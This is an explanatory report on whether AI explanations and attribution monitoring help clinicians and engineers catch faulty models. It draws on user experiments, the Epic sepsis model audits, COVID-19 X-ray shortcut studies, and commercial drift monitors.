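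According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier experiments looked more favourable to explanations because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people using it. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise their accuracy in such a test, but leaving the decision to the AI would raise accuracy more.

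Incorrect explanations can do harm even when the advice is correct. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, paired correct advice with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up flawed reasoning from the explanations, and the effects lasted after they stopped working with the AI. A hospital that checked only whether its staff made correct decisions with the model would miss this harm.

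### Seeing how a simple model works

A readable model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but people may still overlook its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

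The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked for ordinary apartments but priced one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to that price than people who saw a black box. They were better at predicting the two-feature model's output but worse at noticing when it was wrong.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning, but largely disappeared for those who were told that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers think the formula gave people too much to take in, so they missed how unusual the apartment was. The participants were members of the public. A doctor who used the same sepsis score every day might find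 its formula less distracting.

A hospital could easily try both remedies. Software that checks inputs could give the warning, much as COMPOSER already marks unfamiliar patients. Asking for the doctor's own judgement first takes time, but it gives the hospital a record of when the model changed the doctor's mind.

### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly finds that adding an explanation to a prediction helps people only a little. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation alone made no significant difference.

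Medical studies are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (16%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the scans again, since the conditions came one after another.

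Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence in their diagnoses, but often increased mental effort too. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Greater trust is useful only if the advice is sound, so these ratings can't replace testing whether clinicians catch wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for explanations in ordinary language. They raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no effect to 33%. In the two direct comparisons, the share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. The explanations did not make people measurably worse at overriding wrong advice, but splitting the AI's advice by type of data did.

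Fluent text can also simply persuade people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) collected 6,400 decisions and found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation. Explanations written to be most persuasive had less effect, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

### Where explanations have helped

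In several of the positive studies, people could check the AI's answer for themselves. The book reviews are the best example, because a reader who doubts the AI can reread the review. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* also found that, in some cases where the reader and the AI were both wrong about a radiology report, seeing the AI's explanation led the reader to the right answer. The researchers think the explanation prompted people to reconsider their own judgement. A heat map for a subtle pneumonia is harder for a doctor to check, because deciding whether the highlighted area is diseased is as hard as making the original diagnosis.

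Explanations may also work better when they match the decision. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists relevant, good-quality explanations and a fit with clinical reasoning among the factors that helped clinicians trust an AI to the right degree. In one study it describes, clinicians received some deliberately wrong recommendations, and explanations improved their overall performance, which counted both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

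A hospital would also want to know whether clinicians respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test this. Clinicians chose an insulin dose without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation as well. The researchers repeated the exercise with randomly scrambled explanations, without telling the clinicians. The repeat covered only ten cases, too few to show reliably whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

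It is still unclear how much these features caused the better results, because the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. Its first study showed the prediction and the explanation in stages to separate their effects. A hospital could test its own alerts this way before paying for an explanation tool.

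### The engineer who watches thousands of cases

Explanations that don't help doctors at the bedside may still be useful for monitoring. Suppose an X-ray model has the age bias from Jabbour's study, and 150 of a hospital's patients this month are 80 or over. The model flags nearly all of them for pneumonia. Each doctor sees only a few of these patients, and pneumonia is common at that age, so no single alert looks strange. A data scientist who grouped the alerts by age would see the problem at once. One who hadn't thought of age might still find it by averaging the heat maps and asking a radiologist why the maps highlight the bones.

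There is much less evidence about engineers, and it isn't reassuring. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted income from 1994 census data. Six used a readable additive model and five used SHAP on boosted trees. The exercise contained six common problems, and participants identified 2.5 of them on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one.

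One problem was a crude fix for missing data. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. Another accepted it, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, but the researchers had asked them about it directly.

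Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them falsified charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion or call it unready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it ready to deploy. Participants using the additive model read its charts more accurately than those using SHAP read theirs. Caruana, who developed such additive models for the pneumonia data, was one of the researchers.

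A later experiment comes closer to testing whether the tools help. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to an ordinary programming notebook or one of four explanation tools. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and model. The notebook group got 59% right in an average of 20 minutes, while the groups with tools got 41% to 44% right in three to five minutes. The researchers concluded that people with charts settled for the first answer that seemed good enough. Interactive tools did no better, although the researchers had hoped they would encourage more thought.

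The questions may have exaggerated the harm. Each included a wrong answer chosen to look right on the charts, and the notebook group could see at least one of those charts only by asking for a hint. The test also lasted minutes, while an engineer can spend days investigating an alarm. The difference in how long the groups took is still striking, because nobody had told the groups with tools to hurry.

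Training might help, but the evidence conflicts. In the 2020 study, more experienced data scientists were harder to fool with falsified charts, but the 2024 experiment found no sign that experience protected people. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Novices used the tools out of curiosity, while experts wanted efficiency and were more cautious. The study did not measure whether that caution helped them find more faults.

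An explanation can help someone who has time to study it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the model's formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew where it would fail. The same formula distracted people who were pricing a single apartment. None of these experiments tested whether engineers given a stream of attributions from a deployed model noticed a failure sooner than colleagues without them.

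### From the laboratory to the ward

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. When two randomly assigned groups see the same cases and advice, but only one sees explanations, any difference in their decisions beyond chance must come from the explanations. Hospital records rarely allow this comparison, because staff choose which explanations to open.

Laboratory tasks usually give people one case at a time and ask them to focus on it, whereas a nurse with several patients may never open the explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's ability. Three of these also found some over-reliance or similar bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. Time pressure probably makes people rely more on advice that comes with an explanation, but the main experiments discussed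 here did not vary time pressure.

Clinicians also have information and options that participants in the experiments lacked. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence contradicting an AI, notes that real doctors can draw on a patient's history and the course of the disease, and can usually choose among more than two actions. The researchers think participants, who didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, probably assumed someone had. A doctor who can examine the patient or order another test might catch an error that a survey participant would miss.

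Laboratory tasks also leave out the sepsis errors that matter most. Participants in Jabbour's study saw a prediction in all six AI cases, whether the model rated an illness as likely or not. On the ward, the six sepsis patients whom the model misses each month are among 880 who set off no alert. Explanations that appear only with alerts can't help the nurse notice these six patients.

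## What audits and records of real systems show

Nobody on the ward sees which patients a sepsis model has missed, but an audit can count them afterwards. Audits and incident records also show how people first noticed a fault, and sometimes whether an explanation helped them.

### The Epic sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known audit of this kind. It checked the scores that Epic's sepsis model gave to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

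The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model set off an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About one alert in eight was correct. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model could have sped up.

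The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with outcomes, without using explanation methods. Karandeep Singh, one of the team, traced it to Epic's training labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

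An explanation might have revealed part of this. The model was a logistic regression, which people can read if they have the weights, so secrecy was a bigger obstacle than complexity. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so a clinician who saw them on a list of important features would have had good reason to worry. *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a later Michigan study that measured the effect. The model scored 87% on predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case the last is barely better than chance. However, attributions could not have shown that the billing codes were a poor label, because they describe only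 what the model does with its inputs.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations, so Michigan's result was not the lowest.

### What happened to the product

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on this version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan audit appeared, and had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model consists of boosted trees, which Epic's customers can tune on their own patients' records.

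In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. In each system, they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
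| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the old one everywhere they were tested. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version is also harder to interpret, but Epic replaced the labels and added local tuning at the same time, so these results don't show that the gain in accuracy required a less interpretable model.

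The thresholds differ so much that a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. False alarms also remain common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would mean the model caught about 42% of cases there. The labels may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a case counted as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may have prompted those orders.

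As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan audit. They may have had reasons to keep it. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's alerts. The trial predates the new version's release, so it presumably tested the old one. A weak model can still help if it prompts staff to act sooner, which AUC doesn't measure.

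### COVID-19 X-rays

Explanations were more useful in a study of COVID-19 detectors. Early in the pandemic, several teams published neural networks that appeared to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what they relied on. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources would separate positive from negative images perfectly.

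The problem first appeared when the researchers tested the networks on labelled X-rays from Spanish hospitals, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

The researchers then used heat maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted image edges, arrows and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The network altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed the letters and changed the borders.

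The experiments with planted tags showed that a map can highlight a mark that the network ignores, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received a letter typical of the positive set and fell when it received one typical of the negative set. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image raised the odds too, so the networks were also using the patient's position.

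The position shortcut also worked on the Spanish images, so even the remaining accuracy came partly from shortcuts. A hospital that relied only on an outside test set would have missed this. The results support using explanations to form suspicions and then testing each one by changing the image. The researchers go further and conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. These networks were copies built for the study, not systems used on patients, but the same flaw would have mattered in any hospital that adopted the originals.

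Heat maps are less suited to finding shortcuts that affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for these without explanation methods, using classifiers that each specialise in one possible shortcut, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, the shortcut is present. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A hospital could run this check before anyone trains a model, although it only finds shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

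### Drift that accuracy did not register

The Ontario study *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached three hospital sites. The model looked for 14 findings, and its average AUC hardly changed during the first wave. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs still detected the arrival of COVID-19 patients, and later the end of the wave, though with a delay. The study did not use an explanation method.

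They present this as drift that performance tracking missed. It could also count as a false alarm, since the model apparently still recognised its 14 findings as well as before. But COVID-19 was presumably not one of the 14, so the accuracy score could not show that the model had no category for a new disease. A hospital would want to know that, and the drift test could have prompted someone to check.

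Averaging also hid some changes. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, scores averaged over all findings moved by less than 3%, while scores for some individual findings moved more. The drift test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

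### Attribution alarms in commercial products

Amazon added attribution monitoring to its SageMaker Model Monitor in December 2020. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe how it works. The software computes SHAP values for live data, ranks the features, and compares the ranking with the one from the training data:

NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)]

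Here fᵢ is the feature in position i in the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature in that position in the live data, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. Identical rankings give a score of 1, and the software raises an alert when the score falls below 0.9.

These defaults would miss many of the changes a hospital might care about. Suppose the sepsis model's average attributions in training were 0.30 for lactate, 0.20 for temperature and 0.10 for age. If lactate and temperature swap places, the score is 0.439/0.476, or 0.92, which does not trigger an alert. If the whole order reverses, the score falls to 0.79 and triggers one. The live attributions affect the score only through their order, so lactate's could fall from 0.30 to 0.21 without changing the score, as long as it stayed in first place.

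Nigenda and colleagues draw on more than two years of customer use, but they don't describe an attribution alarm that caught a real fault. Their case study concerns bias between groups. In one customer example, a lender made applicants' age optional, and a check on the inputs detected the missing values. In another, interest rates had fallen, and a comparison with true outcomes showed that the loan model was rejecting too many people. In *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, illustrates the attribution alarm with a hypothetical college admissions model. AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it.

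Nigenda and colleagues cite a Google article, *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021), for the claim that attribution drift gives early warning. Taly and Sato report that in October 2019 a Google engineer received an alert that one feature of a content recommendation model had suddenly lost importance. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Another team produced the feature, and moving it to new infrastructure had left many of its values missing. After the engineer retrained the model, two other features took over and accuracy recovered.

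An attribution alarm caught this real fault in production, though a simple count of missing values should have caught it too. Unlike the count, the attribution also showed that this gap affected the model's predictions, which is useful when hundreds of features have gaps. The account comes from a company announcing a product, and it leaves out how many other alarms were false.

Taly and Sato acknowledge that the method can fail. In one of their examples, the true outcome is positive when exactly one of two signs is present. The second sign never occurred in the training data, so the model learned to use only the first. If the second sign later appears in every case, every prediction is wrong, but the attributions do not change. An input monitor would detect the change at once. They recommend using both kinds of monitoring.

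Meta uses attributions for a different purpose, to find the cause of a problem after outcome data have revealed it. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes this for advertising models, whose labels arrive within hours. When the number of clicks no longer matches the number predicted, the software takes up to 10,000 examples from before the problem and up to 10,000 from during it. It replaces each feature in turn with a default value, measures how much the prediction changes, and lists the 30 features whose importance has shifted most for an engineer to investigate.

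The researchers tested the method on 11 cases of corrupted data, ten of them simulated and one reproducing a fault they had diagnosed in practice. The list included at least one corrupted feature in every case, and 15 of the 22 corrupted features overall (68%). A method based on correlations, which needs less computation, found 7 of 20 (35%) in the ten cases where it could run. In one of those cases, it found all three corrupted features, while attributions found only one. The researchers don't report how often engineers investigated features that turned out to be fine.

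This arrangement avoids the main weakness of attribution alarms because outcomes establish that something is wrong, and attributions are used only to narrow the search for the cause. It also helps practitioners find which part of a system caused a problem, the challenge they report most often. The hospital could do the same once chart reviews showed a fall in sensitivity, although it would start weeks later than Meta. Explaining the errors that exposed a temporary fault in one hospital's anaesthesia data also required known outcomes.

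### Language models in finance and other regulated work

Banks have begun to study explanations based on a language model's internals. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater of Barclays applied mechanistic interpretability to trading, sentiment analysis, bias and the detection of made-up answers. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already explored the approach for financial services. A monitor based on this approach would record the model's activations as it reads or writes a document, separate them into features with a sparse autoencoder, and raise an alarm when a worrying feature becomes active.

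Tatsat and Shater wrote in 2025 that the approach was not yet widely adopted. In October 2026, they spoke with Cesa and Cardona Castellanos about their method for monitoring AI, for the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, so the work has continued. But their published results come from experiments, which are weaker evidence than a log of alarms from a live system. A bank that rents a closed model also couldn't use the approach without the supplier's help. In the auditing games, features that seemed to track a fault were also active on unrelated text, so a bank would have to find out how often this causes false alarms.

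*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that scored access requests for risk, under US rules on managing model risk. The system correctly flagged dangerous requests, but its attributions kept crediting geography when the model was responding to people's behaviour, which was correlated with geography. As a result, engineers spent time debugging the wrong feature, and the audit documents recorded a false reason for each decision. The error became clear when somebody changed the geography feature and the score barely moved.

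Pandey describes six other kinds of failure in live systems. In one, a profile service kept timing out and the software silently filled in old or default values, which led to wrong approvals. Staff found the problem by matching the delays against changes in the decisions. Explanations didn't reveal the problem in any of the seven cases, and in the geography case the explanation was itself the problem. Pandey is an independent researcher who proposes their own monitoring framework and doesn't name the organisations or publish data from them. The account shows how such a failure can happen, but not how common it is.

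### Recalls and incident reports

Medical device regulators keep the largest public records of faults. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 78% of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared for the US market are for radiology. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled few such devices. Missing information about clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This is only an association, but it fits the Epic case, in which a test on real patients would have revealed the problem before hospitals bought the model. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) had already investigated the same link.

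A low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the devices work well, because withdrawal decisions rely on poor reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many entries were missing, vague or misleading, and none of the reports gave the size or make-up of the training data. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* found similar problems in several countries. Device classifications have no codes for AI, so the researchers had to find relevant reports largely by hand. In the US, reporting adverse events is voluntary for clinicians and patients, though not for manufacturers.

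These systems suit faults that someone notices as they happen, such as a device that stops working. When a sepsis model gives no alert, the nurse sees an ordinary patient who later becomes ill, and has no particular reason to blame the software. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan only when they compared the scores with the patients' records. The US reports also lack even basic facts about a model's training data, so they are unlikely to show whether an explanation could have revealed the fault.

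### Failures that leave no record

Published cases can establish that faults occurred and how people found them, but not how often explanations miss faults, because a case is usually published only after somebody has found a fault. Suppose 100 hospitals use X-ray models with a hidden shortcut, and staff at all of them look at heat maps. At ten hospitals, the maps reveal the shortcut and the staff publish what they found. At the other 90, the maps look reasonable, so the staff have nothing to report. The literature would then contain ten successes and no failures, although the maps had failed at 90 hospitals.

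The evidence against explanations has the same problem. Outcome data revealed the Epic model's faults, but nobody had first tried to find them with attributions, so the case doesn't show that attributions would have missed them.

A hospital could measure one kind of silent failure itself. Each month, staff could take a random sample of alerts, reset the reading that the attribution ranks highest to a typical value, and count how often the score barely changes. This test exposed the error about geography, and it needs no labels. If none of 100 sampled alerts failed the test, the true failure rate would probably be below 3%. Staff would have to examine each failure individually, because a second abnormal reading can also be enough to keep the score high.
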